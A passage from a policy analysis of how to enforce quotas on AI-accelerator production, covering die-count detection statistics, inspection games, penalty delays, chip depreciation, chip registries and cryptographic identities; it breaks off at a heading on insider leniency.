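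1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.69) ≈ 0.17,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The inspectors catch the fab only about 17 percent of the time, although the hidden dies would earn the $4 billion of the base example. If they wanted a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, they would catch it about 5 percent of the time.

A better estimate of yield helps a great deal. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

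| What the inspectors know | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Shortfall they must tolerate | Chance of catching 200,000 hidden dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to within 2 points | 288,000 dies | 474,000 dies | 17% |
| Yield to within 1 point | 144,000 dies | 237,000 dies | 40% |
| Yield to within half a point | 72,000 dies | 118,000 dies | 87% |
| A count of every die, good or bad, with a 0.1% error | 14,400 dies | 24,000 dies | Almost 100% |

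### Counting every die

The method in the last row of the table works because it doesn't depend on yield. The 240,000 wafers contain 14.4 million dies, and each must be in a shipment, in stock or in the scrap. A fab that hides 200,000 good dies by calling them defective will report 5.96 million rejects but have only 5.76 million in the scrap.

The fab could leave the good dies in the scrap until the inspectors had gone. The good dies would then make up 3.4 percent of the pile, and a random sample of 100 rejects would contain at least one of them 97 percent of the time. One working die is weak evidence of cheating, because honest fabs also reject some dies that pass a second test. A larger sample would show a clear difference. If 1 percent of an honest fab's rejects pass, inspectors who retest 1,000 should expect about 10 working dies from an honest fab and about 43 from a fab hiding good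 dies.

The fab could also replace the missing dies with real duds from undeclared wafers, but it would then also have to falsify the counts of blanks and exposures. The method works only if the fab keeps its scrap. The certified-destruction rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require this if it covered bare dies.

### Testing over several periods

Inspectors who can't count every die can wait and test several years of production together. A fab that hides 200,000 dies a year hides 800,000 over four years, but the uncertainty only doubles, to 576,000, as long as the errors in the yield estimate are independent from year to year. A single test of the four-year total has a 40 percent chance of catching the fab, still with a 5 percent false alarm rate.

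Four separate annual tests do worse, catching the fab only about 22 percent of the time, because keeping their combined false-alarm rate at 5 percent requires a much stricter threshold each year. In the models that game theorists have solved, the cumulative total is also the inspectors' best test when it doesn't matter how soon they find the diversion. Timing usually does matter with AI chips, because a buyer can train a model long before the fourth year's accounts arrive.

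Waiting doesn't improve detection if the same error recurs every year. If inspectors believe that a process yields 60 percent when it really yields 62, the four-year uncertainty is four times the annual one and the detection rate stays at 17 percent. An independent measurement of yield would help them more than additional years of the same data.

*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when monitoring never ends and both sides discount the future, two averages are enough to judge a test: how long an honest plant operates before a false alarm, and how long a cheating plant operates before a true alarm. With the annual test, the average is 20 years for an honest plant and just under 6 years for a cheating one.

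### Tolerance bands and false accusations

The figure of 17 percent may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the fab cannot predict the inspectors' calculation. A fab that knows the inspectors expect 8.64 million good dies and accept a shortfall of 474,000 can report 8.17 million every year without triggering an alarm. At an average yield, it can hide enough dies for 237,000 accelerators. In a year when the true yield is 62 percent, it can hide enough for 381,000. Any published tolerance effectively raises the quota, here by about 5.5 percent of output.

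Inspectors can reduce this by keeping their own yield estimate secret and basing it on wafers they have tested themselves. A fab that can't see the estimate risks an alarm whenever it hides something, but the risk may still be too small to deter it. If every alarm leads to an investigation that finds the truth, and the penalty is $200,000 per accelerator, the fab's most profitable plan is to hide enough dies for about 64,000 accelerators. That plan has an 11 or 12 percent chance of discovery and an expected profit of about $1.1 billion.

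A cumulative test also reduces the number of dies the fab could hide per year. If errors are independent from year to year, the tolerance over four years is 948,000 dies, or 237,000 a year, half of what the fab could hide under separate annual tests.

More frequent tests produce more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest fab, that fab has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a count of the scrap and a comparison with suppliers' records, and only a gap that survives those checks should lead to a penalty. If those checks are good, inspectors can tolerate more false alarms from the initial test. Raising its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would raise the chance of catching the 200,000 hidden dies from 17 to 44 percent.

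### Inspection games

Scrap counts take time, so inspectors will have to choose when and where to make them, and the fab will try to guess their choice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys game-theoretic models of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources checks a party that can falsify its data to hide illegal actions.

In a simple model, inspectors decide each week whether to check a fab's production thoroughly. If they came every fifth week, the fab would cheat in the other four, so they have to choose at random. In equilibrium, they visit just often enough to make the fab indifferent between cheating and complying. If a visit always exposes cheating, the chance of a visit, q, must equal r/F, where r is the gain from cheating and F is the penalty. With r at $40,000 and F at $200,000, q is 20 percent, or about ten weeks a year. If a visit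 exposes only 80 percent of undeclared runs, q has to be 25 percent.

The fab also cheats at random, at a rate that leaves the inspectors indifferent between visiting and not visiting. If a visit costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm in a week when the fab is cheating, the fab cheats in 2 percent of weeks. This rate doesn't depend on the penalty F, so a higher F lets the inspectors visit less often but doesn't reduce cheating.

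The result changes if the inspectors announce their inspection rate and commit to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. Once the fab knows that the rate q will stay slightly above 20 percent, its best response is never to cheat. The inspectors must then keep paying for visits in which they expect to find nothing. After a few years without finding any cheating, governments will be tempted to cut the budget, so the agreement should set a minimum rate.

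A cheat may also spread the offence over time. Von Stengel presents a model in which someone steals nuclear material in stages until he reaches a target amount. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so he can follow it even though he can't observe them. Committing to this strategy can deter the thefts, but only while he has inspections left. A fab that knew the inspectors had used up their ten visits by August could cheat freely for the rest of the year. Deciding whether to inspect by a separate random draw each week avoids this, provided the budget can cover a year in which the draws require more than ten visits.

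### Presuming that a chip is restricted

Even a well-timed inspection may end with an unexplained discrepancy. The law can then require the manufacturer to prove its innocence, and US export controls already do something similar. Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to send chips above a performance threshold to China. The foundries that made the chips often couldn't tell which ones needed a licence. Contracts could stop them from analysing a customer's design file, and a customer could have a modest die packaged elsewhere into a more powerful product. Some customers also had reason to lie. The Chinese designer Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC that reportedly ended up in a Huawei AI processor.

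The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 addressed this by reversing the presumption. As the law firm WSGR explains, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is restricted and needs a licence for export to any country. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), they must also presume that the chip is meant for data centres. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), justifies its criteria on the grounds that a foundry knows at once which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company, but often has to take the customer's word for performance.

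The rule allowed three exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could become "authorised" if they agreed to provide information about themselves and their orders. And the 24 approved packaging companies could attest that a chip's transistor count was below a set limit. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts that limit at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the date and on whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each quarter, foundries must report which restricted chips they sold to authorised designers, and how many. A quota authority could build on these reports.

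On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left fewer of these exits for designers in places where AI chips need a licence, which now include Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as well as China. Approved and authorised designers keep their route, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule sharply restricts the fast track through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries.

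Within a day, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Until then, TSMC could clear certain designs by checking their computing power itself. Its new guidance generally limits the affected customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes without HBM or advanced packaging, and calls for closer checks on their owners, packaging companies and shipping routes.

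The presumption also affects harmless products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and that the pause threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. A quota that presumed every advanced wafer to be an AI wafer would cause many more of these false alarms, because AI takes only about a tenth of advanced logic capacity.

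A presumption about yield could be cheaper. The authority could charge every declared AI wafer against the quota at a 70 percent yield, the top of Epoch AI's range for the B200, and subtract one die for each extra reject that the fab hands over. The fab with 240,000 wafers would start with a charge of 10.08 million good dies. If it really made 8.64 million, it would have to hand over 1.44 million rejects beyond the 4.32 million that a 70 percent yield implies to lower the charge to the true number. The fab would then have a reason to keep its scrap and open its test records, and any remaining uncertainty would count against its quota.

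This would raise p even if inspectors noticed no more runs than before. If they could prove 90 percent of the runs they noticed instead of 60 percent, p would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the minimum penalty in the base example would fall from $200,000 to about $133,000 per accelerator.

However, the exemptions in the US rule would work poorly under a quota. The rule relies on foundries and packaging companies to vouch for chips, and on large designers to describe their own honestly. That makes sense when the danger is an unknown customer with a false address. Under a quota, the foundry would be a suspect too, and Nvidia, which is on the approved list, would have more to gain from undeclared chips than almost any other company.

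## Delay between offence and penalty

The deterrence condition, pF > r, treats a penalty as if the violator paid it on the day of the offence. In practice, the penalty can come years later. BIS penalised the American toolmaker Applied Materials in 2026 for shipments made between 2020 and 2022. Until it pays, the violator can invest the money it made. A company that earns $40,000 on an undeclared chip and invests it at 15 percent a year, compounded continuously, has almost $73,000 four years later.

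If the violator discounts future money at a yearly rate ρ and pays after T years, a penalty F is worth only F × exp(−ρT) to it at the time of the offence. The deterrence condition becomes

p × F × exp(−ρT) > r.

In the base example, p is 0.2 and r is $40,000. With a delay of four years and a discount rate of 15 percent, exp(−0.6) is about 0.55, so F must rise from $200,000 to about $364,000 per chip, or $36.4 billion for the whole run. Discounting also weakens the deterrent effect of a cut in a later year's quota.

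The 15 percent rate is an assumption. F would have to be $244,000 at 5 percent and $664,000 at 30 percent. The higher rate might suit a struggling foundry, because a 10 percent yearly chance of going bankrupt before it pays adds about ten points to the rate.

### Fines and late confiscation

A chip loses value while a case is pending, whereas a fine keeps its face value. If an accelerator loses 40 percent of its value each year, one that sold for $50,000 is worth about $6,500 after four years. Discounting further reduces the violator's loss from forfeiting the chip. The table shows what each penalty is worth to the violator at the time of the offence, with ρ at 15 percent.

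| Penalty | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $50,000 | $43,000 | $37,000 | $27,400 |
| Seizure of a $50,000 chip that loses 20% a year | $34,400 | $23,700 | $11,200 |
| Seizure of a $50,000 chip that loses 40% a year | $25,800 | $13,300 | $3,600 |

Suppose a company uses its undeclared chips in its own data centres, and seizure is the only penalty. At 40 percent a year, even certain seizure deters the company only if it happens within about four months. After that, each chip has earned back the $10,000 it cost to make.

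If the company has sold the chips, the buyer bears the loss, and the seller suffers only if buyers pay less for chips they might lose. Authorities can avoid both problems by confiscating the original sale price from the seller, which works like a fine.

### How fast accelerators lose value

The 40 percent figure fits the rental market of 2023 to 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average H100 rent at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025, a fall of nearly 40 percent a year. Rents on one-year contracts fell more slowly, from around $3.00 to $1.85, or about 23 percent a year. A chip that lost value at that slower rate would keep 35 percent of it after four years.

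The decline then stopped, and one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Rents remained firm in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October, above the $2.74 transaction rate. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, as reported in 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). By then, Nvidia was shipping large volumes of a platform two generations newer.

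Used B200s were selling for 158 percent of their launch price about a year after shipments began, according to findings from the data firm Silicon Data cited in 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). Seizing a B200 at that point would have cost its owner more than the launch price.

Data on used chips are poor. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, warns that most published figures are asking prices, which differ by sales channel. His figures for a used 40 GB A100 range from $2,000–$4,000, reported by a Reddit commenter, to about $7,800 for refurbished units from specialised dealers. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, adds that the market is so thin that shortages and gluts move prices sharply, so prices at any one time can be misleadingly high or low.

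Another estimate comes from company accounts. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that the big cloud companies spread the cost of a chip over six years, while critics say three. Equal yearly charges over six years leave a third of the cost on the books after four years. In 2025 Amazon told investors it was cutting the life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster, which would leave a fifth after four years. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, but Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that their assumptions are unreasonable. But Rajgopal points out that depreciation spreads a past cost over time and doesn't track what a buyer would pay today.

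### Why a quota could slow the decline

Accelerators seldom wear out before they become obsolete. Zeoli cites an academic computing cluster that replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year, and he puts the physical life of such chips at seven to nine years. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* attributes most of the chips' loss of value to new designs.

A quota limits how many new chips reach the market, so older ones should stay in demand for longer. How much longer depends on what the quota measures. If it counts accelerators, designers can still make each one faster, and old chips will keep becoming obsolete. A quota on computing capacity also limits this source of obsolescence.

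Export controls give some idea of the effect. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000 in June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling into the country. By December, black-market sellers were quoting $3 million for a server with the newer B300 chips but had none in stock, so buyers had to turn to the H200, H100 and A100, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). B300 rents in China rose nearly 10 percent from mid-November, while in the United States, where chips were easier to get, they had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

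Scarcity can't stop the decline completely, because an older chip has fewer years of work left. At a discount rate of 15 percent, an accelerator that earned the same rent throughout an eight-year life would still lose about 35 percent of its value in the first four years. Slower depreciation also makes a new chip worth more to its buyer, which raises the scarcity rent r. This increases both the temptation to cheat and the value of what the authorities can seize.

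### Shortening the wait

The delay between offence and penalty has three stages: production to discovery, discovery to proof, and proof to payment. As an illustration, a four-year delay could consist of 18 months to discovery, another 18 to proof and another 12 to payment.

Continuous monitoring shortens the wait for discovery, which also keeps the covert production run small. Inspectors who compare suppliers' records every month and count scrap as it accumulates could find a discrepancy within weeks. If they cut the first 18 months of the delay to three, the necessary F in the base example falls from $364,000 to $302,000.

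Proof takes less time if the manufacturer has to explain the discrepancy and the evidence still exists, which is another reason to make fabs keep their scrap. The authority could also stop the fab from making or shipping AI chips during the investigation. The company would start losing money at once, which would add pressure to cooperate. Such a halt would extend the rule against unmonitored production in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the halt halved the time from discovery to proof, F would fall further, to $270,000.

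The pressure would fall mainly on the chip designer. Each week of a halt at the fab with 240,000 wafers a year would delay about $78 million of wafer revenue, at Epoch AI's price of $17,000 per wafer. It would also delay about 83,000 accelerators, on which the designer would earn $3.3 billion at the base example's margin.

Stopping an entire line would ruin unfinished wafers, since some steps must follow one another within hours. The authority could instead forbid new wafer starts, or let production continue and lock the finished accelerators in a sealed store. At a depreciation rate of 40 percent a year, storage costs the owner about 1 percent of the chips' value per week. Storage also keeps the chips away from buyers, and inspectors can check a sealed store more easily than which products a running fab is making.

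A mistaken halt could badly harm an honest fab, so the authority should make the same follow-up checks before a halt as before a penalty. It should also set an end date for the halt and compensate the fab if the discrepancy turns out to have an innocent explanation.

Appeals can delay payment long after the authorities have proved the offence. Money held in advance, such as a deposit, removes this delay. In the example, it would cut the wait to one year and the required F to $232,000. A deposit does not preserve the value of chips subject to seizure, so the authorities need to impound these as soon as they discover them, before the buyer can use them through years of litigation.

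### Limitation periods

A long delay can also let the violator escape the penalty entirely. US law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a securities-fraud case, the Supreme Court ruled that this period starts when the fraud occurs, even if nobody has discovered it. In 2024, Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of the main US sanctions law. EU antitrust cases also have a five-year limit, but it starts only when a continuing offence ends, and steps in the investigation restart it.

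The harm a time limit does depends on how quickly the authorities discover violations. Suppose they discover a finished run at a yearly rate h and punish it immediately, but can do so only for L years. The expected penalty, discounted to the time of the offence, is then

F × h/(h + ρ) × (1 − exp(−(h + ρ)L)).

If the annual discovery rate h and the discount rate ρ are both 15 percent, the fine F must exceed $80,000 per chip with no time limit, $84,000 with a ten-year limit and $103,000 with a five-year limit. If h is only 2 percent, the figures are $340,000, $416,000 and $594,000. A short limit raises the required fine most when discovery is slow, as it may be for a well-hidden run.

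Ten years seems a sensible minimum for the period after a fab quota violation during which it can be penalised. Undeclared accelerators could work for seven to nine years, and one with an unlisted serial number could turn up in a data centre at any point. The drawback is that honest fabs would have to keep their production records for just as long.

### Interest and inflation

Charging interest from the date of the offence offsets part of the effect of the delay. If the authority adds 5 percent a year and the violator discounts at 15 percent, the necessary F for a four-year delay falls from $364,000 to $298,000. Only interest at the violator's own discount rate would cancel the effect. Interest that starts at the judgment compensates only for the time between judgment and payment.

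Indexing the penalty ceiling to inflation helps less, because it only restores the real value that inflation removes. At 3 percent inflation, a ceiling fixed in dollars loses 11 percent of its real value in four years. Neither remedy helps if the company has gone bankrupt by the time it must pay, and a larger debt may make bankruptcy more likely.

### Buyers who want a temporary lead

Discounting is a less accurate model of a government or an AI company that wants chips to get ahead of its rivals. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 B200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than that. Seizing the chips later would not remove the trained model, which the buyer could have copied many times.

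Such a buyer may also expect its lead to protect it from punishment. A government that believes advanced AI will give it a decisive military or economic advantage may assume that it will face the penalty only if the project fails. Raising F or charging interest does little to deter a government that reasons this way.

The fab can still be deterred because it wants money, but a determined buyer can pay it to take the risk. In the base example with a four-year delay, a penalty of $364,000 per chip amounts to an expected loss of $40,000 today. A buyer could cover this by paying $90,000 for each chip instead of $50,000, which adds $4 billion for the whole run, a price some governments might consider cheap.

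The authorities have to stop these buyers' chips before anyone uses them. If inspectors reconcile each batch of wafers in the ten to sixteen weeks between fab and shipment, they can hold the dies at the packaging plant. The agreement could also forbid packaging companies to release any accelerator until its batch has passed the checks. Stopping secret packaging lines as well would require memory makers to withhold HBM from undeclared plants.

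## Registries of licensed chips

Undeclared chips that leave the packaging plant still need buyers, and the scarcity rent r depends on what those buyers will pay. A registry lists every chip made within the quota. If data centres, repairers and software suppliers turn away unlisted chips, undeclared chips sell at a discount. A registry therefore mainly lowers r, whereas inspections and fines raise pF.

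### How a discount lowers the penalty

The accelerator in the base example costs $10,000 to make and sells for $50,000. The table shows how r and the penalty needed at p = 0.2 change when an unlisted accelerator sells for less.

| Discount | Price | r | Minimum F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 25% | $37,500 | $27,500 | $137,500 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
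| 70% | $15,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 80% | $10,000 | Zero | None |

The discount comes entirely out of the seller's profit, because an unlisted chip costs as much to make as a listed one. Halving the price therefore removes more than 60 percent of r. If a surge in demand doubled the legal price to $100,000, the same discount would bring r back to $40,000. Seizure alone would still be too weak a penalty, because losing a $25,000 chip deters the seller only if p is above 0.6, compared with 0.8 without the registry.

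A 50 percent discount requires buyers to expect serious trouble. Suppose a chip earns a steady rent for T years, the buyer discounts future income at a yearly rate ρ, and inspectors find and confiscate unlisted chips at a yearly rate h. The buyer will then pay this fraction of the listed price:

[(1 − exp(−(ρ + h)T)) / (ρ + h)] ÷ [(1 − exp(−ρT)) / ρ].

With T at five years, ρ at 15 percent and h at 25 percent, the fraction is 61 percent. If the lack of updates and repairs also cuts the chip's useful output by a fifth, it falls to 49 percent. Without that loss of output, h would have to be about 38 percent to halve the price. Fining the buyer as well would lower the price further.

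### Serial numbers, keys and locations

The simplest registry is a ledger of chip transfers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one in which each chip gets a physical identifier during production, and chipmakers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Auditors can then work out who is liable if a chip goes missing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also record each chip's declared use, and flag a chip registered to one laboratory that suddenly reports activity from another region. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also calls it a near-term option, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

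Anyone can copy a serial number, but a cryptographic identity is harder to copy because it relies on a secret key inside the chip. The registry's server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the server checks the signature against the matching public key in the registry. Advanced AI chips already contain unique keys of this kind, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

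The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip between a chip and a trusted "landmark" server takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip can delay its answer to seem further away, but it can't seem closer. The method needs an update to the chip's firmware (its built-in software), and it doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that tracking must always be on, since owners could otherwise switch it off to hide where they use their chips.

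A fab quota depends more on verifying a chip's identity than its location. Location checks catch registered chips that were smuggled, but they miss unregistered chips, which no one expects to respond. They do help expose chips that use a copied key, because if two chips respond with the same key from Texas and Malaysia, at least one of them is not the registered chip.

### Who would turn unlisted chips away

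Data centre operators could check each chip when they install it, and auditors could repeat the check at random. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres drawing more than a megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, might have to register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits to confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips. Insurers could exclude unlisted chips from their policies, and lenders could refuse them as collateral, since both could lose money if the authorities confiscated the chips.

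The chip's designer has more direct power over the buyer because it can refuse to provide repairs, firmware updates and drivers (the software through which a computer uses the chip). Network equipment could also require every chip to prove its identity before joining a cluster. This would hinder training most, because training needs thousands of chips to work together. These measures would be effective against a foundry that sold finished accelerators without the designer's knowledge. They would not work if the designer took part in the undeclared run, so an independent authority would also have to approve firmware and drivers.

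The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location verification could compromise the systems that the chips power. This objection is stronger against a registry that can disable chips, because an attacker who altered it could shut down legal data centres. It would be safer to let installed chips run and withhold only updates and repairs, but the discount on unlicensed chips would then be smaller.

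### The US Chip Security Act

US lawmakers are considering parts of such a system for a different purpose, to stop smuggling to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add a similar text to the House's annual defence bill. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, which could be on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company or location checks by landmark servers. It would also allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

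That record is optional, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let owners move chips before a scheduled visit.

The text has larger gaps as a way to enforce a quota. It does not direct the department to cover chips inside the United States or any foundries, or to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware. It would not cover a TSMC run that exceeded a quota unless the chips later entered the export system under a false identity.

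The government's costs would be small. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate for the committee version, puts them at ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031. CBO also expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties, so the law might add little to p.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would be in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, first signalled support for a set of chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

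Industry is divided on whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026).

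Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the company had deployed it to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang said at the same hearing that he believed smuggling was taking place. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that Nvidia's tool is opt-in and only reports a chip's location, leaving enforcement to others. Buyers of undeclared chips are unlikely to opt in.

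### Evidence from stolen phones and cars

Nobody has measured how much a registry would lower the price of an undeclared chip. The closest evidence comes from anti-theft schemes for phones and cars, and it mostly covers thefts rather than resale prices.

A phone blacklist lets networks block a handset by its identity number after the owner reports it stolen. American carriers began sharing one in late 2012. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that thieves took 1.6 million phones in the United States that year and 3.1 million in 2013. These estimates give no sign that the blacklist had a large effect, though without a comparison group they don't prove that it failed.

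Locks seem to have worked better. In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which makes a stolen iPhone unusable without its owner's password. New York's attorney general compared the first five months of 2014 with the same months of 2013. In New York City, robberies involving Apple products fell by 19 percent, while robberies overall fell by 10 percent. Thefts of Samsung phones, a rough comparison group because they had no such lock for most of the period, rose by more than 40 percent. Some of that rise may have come from thieves switching brands and some from Samsung's growing sales.

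Research on cars shows a similar difference between marks and locks. From 1987, a US law required manufacturers to mark the main parts of frequently stolen models. The consultancy Abt Associates estimated that marking prevented between 33 and 158 thefts by professionals per 100,000 marked cars, a modest effect when thieves were taking several hundred of every 100,000 cars each year. The engine immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without the right key, had a much larger effect. The European Union made it compulsory on new cars from 1998. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared Dutch theft rates for cars built in different years and estimated that the immobiliser cut thefts by about half, even after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars.

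Tracking also deters thieves, but some steal elsewhere instead. Ford installed hidden radio trackers in some models in certain Mexican states. The economist Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found that this reduced thefts of the equipped cars by 48 percent, and that extra thefts in states without the tracker offset 18 percent of the reduction.

A chip registry would have to list the permitted chips and treat all others as suspect, unlike a stolen-phone blacklist, because an undeclared chip has no victim to report it. Pakistan has kept a list of permitted phones since around the start of 2019, and its networks block unregistered handsets. Its telecoms regulator reported that legal imports rose from about 17 million phones in 2018 to 28 million in 2019. The rise suggests that many buyers switched to legal phones once illegal ones stopped working, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other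 causes. Some sellers responded by copying registered identity numbers onto unregistered phones.

Blocking also works only where networks take part. Reported phone thefts in London rose from about 29,000 in 2020, a pandemic year, to about 81,000 in 2024, and police traced many of the phones to China. Police said in 2025 that street thieves received up to £300 for a handset that could sell there for as much as £4,000, so middlemen took most of the gain. A foundry selling through smugglers might also receive much less than the final price, which would lower its r. But a foundry has far more bargaining power than a street thief.

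### Cloned identities and untrusted fabs

Copied phone identities can spread widely before anyone notices. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,000 phones sharing one identity number. Putting a secret key in each chip makes copying harder for outsiders, but a fab that installs the keys and keeps a record of them could still make two chips with the same key for every entry in the registry.

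Even a small random audit can expose a fab that gives undeclared chips the identities of listed ones. Suppose a fab makes 100,000 undeclared accelerators and gives each one the identity of a different listed chip. If auditors check 2 percent of all accelerators at random, they should find both chips for about 40 of the shared identities, because 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 40. This works only if the undeclared chips are in data centres that auditors can enter. The fab could also reuse the identities of broken chips, so the authority would have to cancel a chip's identity when it certifies the chip's destruction.

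Another defence is to identify each chip by tiny physical differences that arise during manufacturing, an approach that *5G CATS* attributes to Tee and Happel. The fab would struggle to reproduce these differences, but it could still register extra chips if it ran the registration itself. An independent body should therefore register the chips and issue only as many certificates as the quota allows. Even then, the fab might build a hidden weakness into the circuit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and warns that insecure chips may need replacing.

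Registries may also miss chips made before they began. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that developers could combine tracked chips with older, unregistered ones to train a model above a legal threshold without the regulator's knowledge. Owners of undeclared chips might also claim they bought them before the registry began. A deadline for registering existing chips would weaken that excuse, and the claim would be plainly false for chip designs newer than the registry.

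### Buyers who would pay close to full price

Buyers who write their own software don't need the chip designer's help. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Huawei designs its own accelerators and writes the software for them, so it would not be affected if Nvidia refused to supply drivers. Google and Amazon also design accelerators for their own data centres. A resale discount doesn't affect an undeclared chip that is never sold, and only audits of those data centres would reduce its value.

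A government that runs its own data centres can keep auditors out, protect its suppliers and do without insurance. Companies under export controls can't buy a listed chip at the legal price of $50,000, so they may pay even more for an unlisted one. A buyer who wants a temporary lead in AI cares little about losing several years of updates.

Cloud companies that rent to the public, firms that borrow against their chips, and anyone who expects to resell chips would demand the deepest discounts. Small private buyers fall in between, because they need outside support but are harder to audit. *The Closing Window* recommends limiting direct sales to them and offering them remote access to large data centres instead.

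The seller will favor the buyers who pay most. Suppose buyers beyond the registry's reach will take 30,000 undeclared accelerators at $45,000 each, while everyone else offers $25,000. With p = 0.2, a penalty F of $75,000 per chip removes the expected profit on sales to ordinary buyers, but the company could make only the 30,000 chips and still expect to earn $600 million. Deterring this smaller run would require an F of $175,000, only an eighth less than the penalty needed without a registry.

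## Leniency and rewards for insiders

The people who organise an undeclared run know about it from the start, while inspectors have to infer it from records and scrap. If one of the organisers talks, the authorities may learn within a day what an audit could take years to find.

### How many people would know

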